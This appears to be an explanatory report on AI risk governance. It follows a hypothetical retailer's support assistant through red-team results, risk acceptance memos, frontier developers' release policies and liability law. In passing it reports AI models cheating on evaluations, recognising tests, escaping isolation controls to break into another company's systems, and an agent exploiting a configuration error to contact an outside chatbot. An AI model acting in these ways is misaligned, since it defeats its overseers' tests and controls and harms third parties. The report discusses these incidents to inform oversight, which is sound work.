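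Manage 1.4 calls for documentation. Telling the people affected and informing downstream parties of known limitations and the requirements for safe operation are only suggested actions. The model's developer could therefore document a weakness, never mention it to the retailer, and still meet the outcome as worded. The retailer should ask for the list of documented weaknesses before signing the contract. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

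### What a reader can check in the GPT-5.6 system card

A system card is a developer's public account of a model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card on July 9, 2026. Some of its results include enough detail for a reader to judge them. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the nine hardest hacking challenges that the testing firm Irregular ran. Because the card gives the count, a reader can calculate that the model's true success rate on similar challenges could still be as high as 28%.

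The card links to a report by METR, an independent evaluator, so readers can also compare it with OpenAI's summary of METR's tests. The summary discloses that METR did not consider its measurement of the model's abilities robust, because the model cheated unusually often. The results from GPT-Red are dated August 3, so readers can tell that they were not published at launch.

Four private red-teaming organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI reports that it mitigated all their findings before launch. This claim is harder to check because the section on those tests does not give the number of findings, their severity or the retest results. "Mitigated" could mean that engineers removed a fault or that a filter now blocks one example of it, so the retailer's lead would not close a finding on that word alone.

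The best evidence about the remaining vulnerabilities is in the section on the AI Security Institute. OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the Institute reported, but the Institute expects further testing to find similar ones. A reader who saw only the claim about the four private testers could easily conclude that no known kind of attack still worked.

The card also includes forecasts of how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. The GPT-5.5 card contained forecasts too, but OpenAI has since changed its method so much that it could not fairly compare them with what happened. OpenAI intends to make such comparisons possible in future cards, but until then readers have to take the forecasts partly on trust.

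Readers must also trust OpenAI's decision to launch. The safeguards section is a public summary of an internal report that OpenAI used to decide that the safeguards were sufficient, so readers cannot tell whether the full evidence justified that decision.

### Reports from outsiders

Customers and independent researchers will find flaws that the retailer's team missed, and they need somewhere to report them. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed. Their work builds on a March 2025 paper, also led by Longpre, which counts any behaviour that could violate a safety or security policy as a reportable flaw, even if it has harmed no one.

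Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they differ widely. OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form for MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has 53. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, and only two ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public, which recipients consider essential for deciding what is urgent. The survey found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models may have to fill in five forms.

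Their open-source system, also called FLARE-AI, replaces these with one form. The reporter first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Otherwise the reporter completes between six and 30 fields and gets a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can keep it or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

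By June 2026, Longpre and colleagues had a working demonstration of their reporting system, and several organisations had committed to receiving reports through it. They developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face and the security coordination centre CERT, among others. They had not yet measured whether it increases reporting or speeds up repairs, and it does not file the incident reports that regulators require.

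A common reporting form will not help much if researchers fear that the recipient will sue them. Majumdar and colleagues called in 2025 for rules of engagement and a "safe harbor", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who test in good faith. A year later, Longpre and colleagues still listed such legal protection as a need.

The retailer can start with a short reporting form on its website, a few rules and a named person who reads the reports. The rules might allow tests on the customer's own orders and forbid keeping anyone else's data. The retailer should promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. If the licensed model causes a flaw, the person who reads the reports should also tell the developer, because other shops may have the same problem.

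### When to withhold details

Developers have a good reason to keep some findings private, since criminals could use a working attack. OpenAI did not publish its scenarios for new biological threats, but shared them with selected outsiders who helped design tests. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so their system does not store reports. It can also send the full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases.

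Publishing a finding can be unsafe even after developers have fixed the problem. A patch to ordinary software usually closes the specific hole, but a blocked jailbreak may still show an attacker where to look for the next one, especially if testers expect to find similar attacks.

Secrecy can also create suspicion. As CSET notes, companies withhold details about testing to protect proprietary data as well as security, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason applies. Participants in its workshop, including some from industry, wanted more openness so that others could assess the tests and agree on good practice. A developer can reduce suspicion by stating what kind of detail it has left out, why, and which outsiders have seen it.

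The retailer could publish that its assistant sometimes gave one customer's address to another during testing, that engineers changed the order system, and that 299 repeats then produced no leak. None of that helps a stalker, as long as the notice omits the wording of the request. The list of untested areas is more sensitive. The director needs to know that no one has tested telephone orders, but a fraud ring could exploit that information, so the retailer should leave it out of the public version until the testing is done.

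## Signing off the remaining risk, and reopening the decision

The retailer's operations director now has the security lead's opinion, the findings with their repairs, and an estimate of what the tests could have missed. After a rough correction for near-duplicate attacks, the estimate is up to $113,000 a year in bad refunds, which exceeds the test plan's limit of $20,000. The director can call off the launch, change the assistant until the estimate is within the limit, or raise the limit and explain why. If the launch goes ahead, someone has to sign for the remaining risk.

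### Who may accept the risk

The person who signs should be able to refuse the launch and should answer for any losses if it goes badly. The security lead can describe the risk better than anyone, but does not control the refund budget and cannot weigh fraud against shorter queues for customers. Giving testers the final signature could also make their tests worse, because a lead who has approved a launch has a reason to call later findings minor.

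An AI tool can't sign off the remaining risk, but its review can still be useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, the company's model. A model can check a long argument for gaps faster than a person can. But the report covers the risks of Anthropic's own models, so a favourable review from one of them is weak reassurance, and people still have to approve the report.

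The product team knows the assistant best and should propose the launch, but it should not decide alone, because its managers probably get the credit for launching on time while the fraud losses come out of another department's budget. Some of the harm also falls outside the company. The director can accept the loss of the retailer's own money more easily than the exposure of a customer's address, because the customer never agreed to the risk. That is a good reason for the test plan's stricter rule on leaks.

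### What the rules on acceptance require

US federal agencies follow the strictest of the main rules. NIST's Special Publication 800-37, the agencies' guide to managing risk in information systems, gives the decision to an "authorizing official", a senior person who takes responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. The system's owner assembles a package with the security plan, the assessors' reports and a plan for fixing the problems they found. The official then either rejects the system or approves it on stated terms, usually until a set date.

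A representative may do almost all the preparation, but only the official may accept the risk and sign. At the retailer, the director could ask an assistant to read the transcripts but not to approve the launch. The deputy who covers when the director is away would need their own full authority, given in writing beforehand.

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is looser. It requires "designated management" to approve the plan for treating AI risks and to accept the residual risks. The organisation chooses who that is, so it could comply by designating a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date.

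Under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Judging each hazard separately is not enough, because ten risks that are tolerable on their own may be intolerable together.

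The Article places the duty on the provider as an organisation and does not name the person who makes the judgement. Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff. After this year's postponement, these duties apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

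The retailer's assistant probably falls outside all three regimes unless the retailer adopts the ISO standard voluntarily. The retailer could still combine their approaches by reducing the risk through design before anyone accepts it, then having one senior person sign off on what remains.

### The three lines and their signatures

Many companies divide this work according to the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body. People in the first line run the product and its controls. Specialists in the second line advise on those controls, check them and challenge the people who run them. Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the whole arrangement works and reports to the board, so that managers cannot suppress its conclusions.

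| Person at the retailer | What the signature means | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager, first line | "This is the build we will launch, and the listed controls are on" | Whether the controls are enough |
| Security lead, second line | "We ran these tests, found these failures and left these areas out" | Whether the retailer should bear the risk |
| Operations director, who runs the first line | "I accept the remaining risk on these conditions until this date" | Whether the process was sound |
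| Head of internal audit, third line | "The retailer followed its own process", or "It did not", some months later | Whether launching was a good idea |

The head of internal audit should not sign the launch memo, because the auditors would be examining their own decision. The security lead belongs in the second line only if the product manager has no say over the lead's pay or promotion. A retailer too small to have an internal audit team could ask someone from finance to do the later check, or hire an outside auditor.

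More signatures can also make people less careful. The product manager may skip a check because they expect the lead to do it, while the lead assumes audit would catch any mistake. It helps to state exactly what each signature covers. If the lead signs only for the tests, the product manager can't later claim that the lead approved the controls.

### How leading developers decide

Developers of the most capable models face the same decision with far more at stake. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability and conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. But oversight can mean anything from a briefing to a veto, so it matters who can stop a release.

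OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that a model must pass a safety review of the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

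A reviewer who first sees a model a week before launch is under pressure to approve it, so it helps to review in stages. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which borrows from aviation and nuclear power, likewise recommends doing risk management before the final training run.

OpenAI also wants developers to write a structured safety document before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about risk of the kind the nuclear industry uses. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a given release may not have a complete one.

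The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the authority to accept any residual risk and decide whether to release. The Safety Advisory Group assesses the risk and advises on it, but it cannot "filibuster", and the company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The board may reverse a decision. These rules allow the people who know most about the risk to be overruled. That is defensible if the reasons are recorded, but would be less so if leadership could replace any adviser who objected.

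Reports from August 2026 raise doubts about how settled these arrangements are. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was coming. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report, disputed by OpenAI, that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. If a company can reorganise its second line shortly before a major release, outsiders have reason to ask who still does the checking.

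Staff without a veto can still influence a release. In September, OpenAI held back a version of its model Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behaviour. The head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*).

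Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company still listed as current in December, internal experts draft a risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and release. After deciding, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

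The order changes if Anthropic's case depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. The board and the Trust must then approve the report themselves. This exception is sensible because every developer could use that argument to justify the same release. The procedure has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took on the officer's role in 2024. A co-founder has the standing to refuse a launch, but also a large personal stake in the company's success.

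GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of Anthropic's policy had a firmer rule, which committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could let the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

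On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a halt to the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can therefore pause releases without a rule that forces it to, but a halt that depends on the chief executive's judgement may end when that judgement changes.

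The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models also requires developers that sign it to define measurable levels of risk in advance, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. They must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about those risks, a division that resembles the three lines with a board above them.

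OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company applies the Code. OpenAI does not release a model whose residual risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. When it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, it has treated the model as having crossed it. OpenAI records why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the Code, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes.

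| Organisation | Who decides on release | Who else can block or reverse it under the policy | Who advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person | The board | The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, when marginal risk is a major part of the case | Internal experts and outside reviewers |
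| The retailer | The operations director | The board | The security lead and the product manager |

None of these developers has accepted the retailer's risk. OpenAI's governance framework covers severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage, and Anthropic's policy covers catastrophic risks. Both companies could fully comply with their policies even if the assistant issued invalid refunds every night.

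### Working out the retailer's decision

The director could ask for more tests, but a cheaper option is to limit what each failure costs. The cautious bound on the yearly loss is:

attempts per day × 365 × upper limit on the failure rate × largest automatic refund

The $113,000 comes from a corrected upper limit of 1.55% and a $200 cap. A smaller cap reduces the loss proportionally, which also allows for more attacks than the retailer expects.

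| Largest refund without human approval | Upper bound at 100 attempts a day | Most attempts a day within the $20,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $113,000 | 17 |
| $35 | $19,800 | 101 |
| $30 | $17,000 | 117 |
| $20 | $11,300 | 176 |

A $35 cap would meet the limit, but two extra attempts a day would break it, so the director chooses $30. Staff must now approve the larger refunds. If there are 60 of those a day and each takes three minutes, the change adds three hours of work a day. The director, unlike a testing tool, is in a position to judge whether the change is worth the extra work.

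The new figure holds only if a successful attack can't collect $30 several times, so the engineers limit the refund system to one automatic refund per order and $30 per conversation. Because this is a new build, the lead tries to issue $31, tries to split a larger refund into parts, and reruns the 3,000 attacks. If all these attempts fail, the bound stays at 1.55%, because repeating the same attacks adds little information.

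Receipts are still a problem, because the upper bound on their success rate is 7.2%. If ten of the 100 daily attempts use receipts, they could cost up to $7,900 a year even with the $30 cap. The other 90 could cost about $15,300, for a total of $23,200, which is over the limit. Adding two upper bounds is somewhat pessimistic, but the director has no good evidence for a lower figure. Until the team has tested receipts properly, staff will approve every refund request that comes with an uploaded file. Even if all the attackers who would have used receipts switch to ordinary chat messages, the upper bound on the yearly loss is $17,000.

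Human approval also needs checking. If the night shift approves refunds in batches without looking at them, the cap won't reduce fraud, because staff will approve the fraudulent refunds that the assistant would have. The $17,000 covers only automatic refunds.

### The memo

The decision should fit on one page, with the test report and the findings attached. The director's memo might read:

> As operations director, with the power to refuse, I approve Build 17 to go live on the website with automatic refunds of up to $30, and I accept the remaining risk described here. We sent 3,000 attacks through the chat window and found no improper refund in the ledger. Many of the attacks were near-copies of each other. Allowing for that, the upper 95% bound on our expected losses is about $17,000 a year at 100 hostile attempts a day, which is within our $20,000 limit. The address leak did not recur in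 299 repeats of the original request. We did not test telephone orders, attacks by warehouse staff, or languages other than English and Spanish, and we have barely tested receipts. We cannot estimate the chance that someone will invent a new kind of attack. Staff must approve every refund above $30 and every refund request with an uploaded file, and the refund system enforces both rules whatever the model does. An engineer who can switch refunds off is on call at all hours. The prompt-injection contractor would keep automatic refunds off at night, because a fraud ring could do most of its damage before morning. I disagree, because the engineer on call switched refunds off in nine minutes in Saturday's drill. This approval expires 90 days after launch, or sooner if anything on the attached list happens. If I have not signed a new memo by then, staff will approve every refund.

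A person can check whether each condition has been met, but nobody could establish later whether the retailer had kept a promise to "monitor the situation closely". The contractor should write the dissent, or at least approve its wording, since a director who summarises an objection may weaken it. The director's answer should appear next to the dissent, so that a later reader can see whether they disagreed about facts or about how much risk to take.

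Anthropic's August report is a much longer counterpart to this memo. It breaks the argument into numbered claims with different degrees of confidence, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. One of the claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The retailer's memo also depends on that claim, so a careful director would ask the lead to defend it before the director signs.

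### What reopens the decision

An expiry date means the director has to review the decision even if nothing seems to have changed. OpenAI decides at least every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, and Anthropic publishes a new risk report every three to six months. The retailer's period is shorter, at 90 days, because it has weaker evidence and no record yet of how the assistant performs with real customers. By the end of that period, it will have a record that includes about 9,000 hostile attempts.

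Some events should reopen the decision before it expires.

| Event | Example at the retailer | What happens until the director signs again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer replaces the licensed model | The old version stays in use, or staff approve all refunds |
| New tool | The assistant gains the power to change delivery addresses | The tool stays off |
| New user group | The shop opens in Poland, or warehouse staff get access | The new group uses the old service |
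| Incident | A confirmed address leak, or 20 improper automatic refunds in a week | The engineer on call switches off the affected function |
| Broken assumption | More than 117 hostile attempts a day, averaged over a week | Staff approve all refunds, or the cap falls to $20 |

The figure of 20 refunds leaves some room for bad luck. If the failure rate were exactly 1.55%, the retailer would expect about 11 improper refunds in a week of 700 attempts. If the attempts were also independent, it would see 20 or more in fewer than one week in a hundred. The figure of 117, from the table of caps, is only 17% above the retailer's estimate. A busy December could exceed it, so the director might prefer to lower the cap to $20 in advance.

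The fraud team also has to estimate how many attempts it misses. If its software detects about half of them, 59 detected attempts a day probably mean 118 in total, which meets the trigger. A lower refund cap may increase the number of attempts, because a fraudster who wants $200 now needs seven successful attempts instead of one.

The bound also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between variants of an attack. If new results suggest that the correlation is above about 0.6, the bound passes $20,000 even if customers and fraudsters behave as before. That should also reopen the decision.

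Not every minor change needs a new memo. OpenAI runs lighter evaluations after some updates to check whether it needs more safeguards or a new report. The retailer could similarly run its regression suite after a minor change to the assistant's instructions and reopen the decision only if a test fails. The security lead should decide which changes count as minor, since the product team has an interest in the answer.

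During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That summer, OpenAI separately found early signs that its model Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites both as reasons for stronger safeguards. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level, which requires stronger protection.

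The rules were also due for review. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The rewrite Constantin reported was under way only two weeks before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. The retailer should likewise review its test plan when the assistant gains abilities that nobody considered when writing the plan.

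### When the signatory has no real power

Putting one name on the memo can create a scapegoat. Suppose the retailer's chief executive has already announced the launch date. The director receives the test report at six in the evening and has to sign by nine the next morning. The director would lose a bonus, and perhaps a job, by refusing. If the assistant then leaks a thousand addresses, the company can dismiss the director, say it has dealt with the problem, and leave the deadline and the testing budget as they were.

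Leaving the memo unsigned would not help, because everyone involved could then say that somebody else had approved the launch, and the chief executive's part in it would be even harder to see. But the objection shows that a signature means little unless the person signing could have refused.

The federal rule partly deals with this. Authorizing officials usually control the system's budget or the work that depends on it, and they cannot delegate the decision. The retailer can apply the same principle when someone more senior makes the decision. If the director asks for two more weeks of testing and the chief executive refuses, the chief executive has made the decision and should sign the memo. The director's request belongs in the section on dissent.

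Whoever has the authority to stop a system must also be able to stop it in practice. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but that stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI now has a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The retailer's nine-minute drill is useful because it shows that refunds can actually be switched off.

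The director also needs time and information. The retailer could require the final report three working days before the decision, and delay the launch if the report is late. The director should be able to open any transcript and speak to any tester without the product manager present. The EU Code asks developers to give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. Wider access to the evidence makes a bad summary easier to challenge. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive material.

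Protection for dissent is harder to guarantee. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. These measures protect people who report a breach, but a director who refuses a launch may simply have judged the risk too high. The retailer could protect the director by removing the launch date from the director's bonus targets and requiring the board's consent for dismissal.

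Directors who expect blame for every loss may refuse useful products, or demand so much paperwork that nobody reads it. The board should therefore judge the decision by what the director knew and did. A director has kept to the memo if bad refunds come to $19,000 in a year when every condition held, but must explain why the cap was off for a month without anyone noticing, even if bad refunds that year come to only $5,000.

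## Dividing the remaining risk among developer, deployer and others

The operations director's memo settles who within the retailer answers for the launch, but not who pays if the assistant harms somebody, since other firms may have helped make it. So far the retailer has built everything except the licensed model. Suppose instead that it hired a software firm, the builder, to make the assistant, and a testing firm to attack it.

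Seven weeks after the launch, a man finds an order number in an email account he once shared with his former wife. He gives the assistant the number and asks when the parcel will arrive, and the assistant replies with the delivery address. She had moved to get away from him and now has to move again, which costs $6,000.

The order system checks that a customer placed an order before releasing its details to them. But the builder had connected delivery updates through a separate tool and left out that check. The testing firm never tested delivery updates and said so in an appendix to its report, but the director's memo did not mention this.

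| Party | What it could know | What it could control | What it could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How readily the model gives out personal data, but not what this delivery tool sends it | The model's training, and warnings to its customers | A great deal, though its contract probably limits the sum |
| Builder | That the delivery tool returns the full address to anyone | Whether the tool checks who is asking | Perhaps less than one large leak would cost |
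| Retailer | The untested areas, customers' complaints and the live logs | The launch, the data within the assistant's reach, and the off switch | Compensation, out of its profits or savings |
| Testing firm | What it tried and what it left out | Its methods and the accuracy of its report | Often no more than its fee |
| Insurer | Claims from many similar firms, and what the retailer disclosed | The price, conditions and exclusions of the policy | Losses that the policy covers |
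| Customer | Almost nothing about the system | Whether to shop there | Nothing, in fairness, but she bears whatever the others don't pay |

The builder could have prevented the leak most easily, with a single check, but it may have the least money. The retailer was the only party that could have postponed the launch. The former husband is most to blame, but he may be unable to pay, and his guilt does not excuse the firms that made his actions easy.

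### Moving the task, the cost and the responsibility

The retailer has outsourced building and testing to other firms. It can also move some of the cost to the builder through an indemnity (a promise to repay certain losses) or to an insurer. But legal responsibility depends on whom the law allows the customer to sue and a regulator to penalise.

The retailer keeps most of its legal responsibility when it hires the builder. The customer gave her address to the retailer and never agreed to seek compensation from a software firm she had not heard of. An indemnity does not bind her either, because it is a promise between the two companies. She can still claim from the retailer, which then has to recover the money from the builder. If the builder has gone bankrupt, the retailer bears the loss.

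Similarly, an insurer can pay a claim against the retailer without becoming the party that leaked the address. Some losses, such as certain fines, may be uninsurable.

Legal responsibility can move when a statute assigns a duty to someone else, or when the injured person validly agrees to give up a claim. More often, the law makes a second party responsible without releasing the first.

### What courts have decided

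Air Canada tried unsuccessfully to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. A linked page on the airline's website gave the opposite rule. On February 14, 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

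The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. But the case is narrow. It was a small claim, and it depended on a finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. A deployer with good test records might contest such a finding. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without producing them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether they would have helped.

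A German court went further by holding a company responsible without asking whether it had been careless. The chatbot of Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company, had described the company's two managing directors as specialists in aesthetic medicine, but they were doctors without that qualification. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making such statements. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct because the company could steer the chatbot with instructions and a keyword filter. Correct programming would not have been a defence, according to *Liability for AI* (Klingebiel, 2026).

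DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) considers the Hamm ruling consistent with *Moffatt*, since both apply ordinary rules to a chatbot's statements. The remedies differ, however, because the Hamm court issued an injunction under unfair-competition law rather than awarding compensation. The judgment was also not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

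On May 28, 2026, the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), rejected a similar argument from Google, whose AI-written search summaries had linked two publishing companies to fraud, apparently by confusing them with other firms. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protection for companies that only host or link to other people's material. It issued a preliminary injunction against most of the disputed statements. According to the security association ASIS, a warning that users should check the answers did not protect Google either, and the company planned to appeal. The OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) reports that a Hamburg court also held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false public statement.

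Google both made and ran the system in the Munich case, so the ruling does not show how a court would divide responsibility between a developer and a retailer. *Mobley v. Workday* is more relevant to that question. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

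On July 12, 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main federal claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to continue. Workday's customers had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to its software, so Workday could be liable as their agent. The court added that employers cannot escape liability by delegating hiring, so vendor liability would add to theirs.

The judge, Rita Lin, tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knows that its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically black college, but the employers do not. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would need to know for a claim of intentional discrimination to succeed. It seemed that nobody would be liable if the vendor could not be liable as an agent.

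The case has grown since then. In May 2025, the court let applicants aged 40 and over pursue age claims together, which Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes as conditional certification. On June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's attempt to dismiss newer claims, including one that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools do not make hiring decisions, and no court has yet decided whether it discriminated.

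*Mobley* also depends on employment statutes that expressly cover "any agent" of an employer, so it would not directly help a customer whose address leaked. Its reasoning would fit the builder better than the testing firm, because the builder's software answers customers on the retailer's behalf, while the testing firm only gives advice. A testing service that automatically approved each new version for launch would be harder to describe as an adviser.

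### Liability under European law

If the leak happened in the EU, the customer would probably claim first under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to compensation from the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use their data. Here the controller is the retailer, which can avoid liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event. The builder may also be liable if it handled the data on the retailer's behalf and either broke its own duties or ignored the retailer's instructions.

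The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers other kinds of harm. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless, and it treats software as a product, including software that runs on a remote server. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, a date the EU corrected in May 2026 from one day later. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

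The Directive would not cover the leak by itself. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted personal files. According to its recitals, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own. The retailer could not use it to recover bad refunds either. But if the former husband injured the customer, or the leak caused her a medically recognised psychological illness, she might have a claim.

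She could bring the claim against more than one firm. The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that has a product designed for it, so the retailer might qualify even though the builder did the work. The maker of a defective component is liable too, and each liable firm can owe her the full amount. A firm that pays can then seek a share from the others. The model developer could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the assistant's design, which seems likely here because the builder left out the check.

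Under the Directive, a contract cannot limit what a firm owes the injured person, and a warning does not make a defective product safe. The former husband's deception would not reduce the firms' liability, though the customer's own fault could. If a firm refuses a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the firm proves otherwise. The appendix about delivery updates could therefore become evidence in court. Leaving it out would have been worse, because the director would have had no chance to act on it.

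The Directive does not make testing firms liable, so the customer would have to sue the testing firm under national law, and might struggle to show that it owed her a duty of care. The retailer has a more direct claim if the firm broke its contract, for instance by reporting tests it never ran. A testing firm is more exposed to liability when its own test causes the damage, as when a badly isolated model attacks an outsider's system.

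A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a clean red-team report would not be enough. The defence may become harder to prove as automated attackers improve and find flaws that earlier tools missed. It would not cover the missing check, which was easy to discover, but it might cover a completely new kind of prompt injection. The victim would then bear the loss, unless her country had removed this defence for the type of product involved, as the Directive allows.

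### Duties under the AI Act

The AI Act mostly assigns duties that apply before anything goes wrong. Articles 25 and 26 concern high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the duties for the uses listed in the Act start on December 2, 2027. The support assistant probably isn't high-risk, but it could become so if the retailer adapted it to screen job applicants.

Under the July 2026 text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a company becomes a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, or if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The original provider, here perhaps the builder, is then no longer the provider of that system. The retailer could therefore take over the provider's legal responsibility without intending to.

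The original provider must still help. Under the July amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider targeted access for testing. But the original provider need not do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The retailer could then have all of a provider's duties without any right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them, so it should check for such a restriction before adapting the assistant.

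Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they find a serious incident, they must inform the provider and the authorities. A company that is both provider and deployer has both sets of duties. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the customer has none of these duties.

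Real supply chains do not always fit these categories. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and one company may fill several of these roles. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (CERRE, 2026) finds that supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the Act's roles suggest. The parties should therefore write down who does what, even when the Act does not require it.

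The Act's transparency rules already affect ordinary support assistants, because customers must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI. The European Union kept August 2, 2026 as the start date for these rules. Telling customers that they are dealing with AI does not excuse the retailer if the assistant leaks their data.

### What contracts can and can't do

Suppose the same fault exposes 1,000 addresses and costs the retailer $400,000 in notices, legal fees and compensation. The builder's contract limits its liability to one year's fees, $60,000. The testing firm's limit is its $25,000 fee, and the model developer's is $10,000. Even if all three owed the maximum, the retailer would recover $95,000 and bear the other $305,000 itself.

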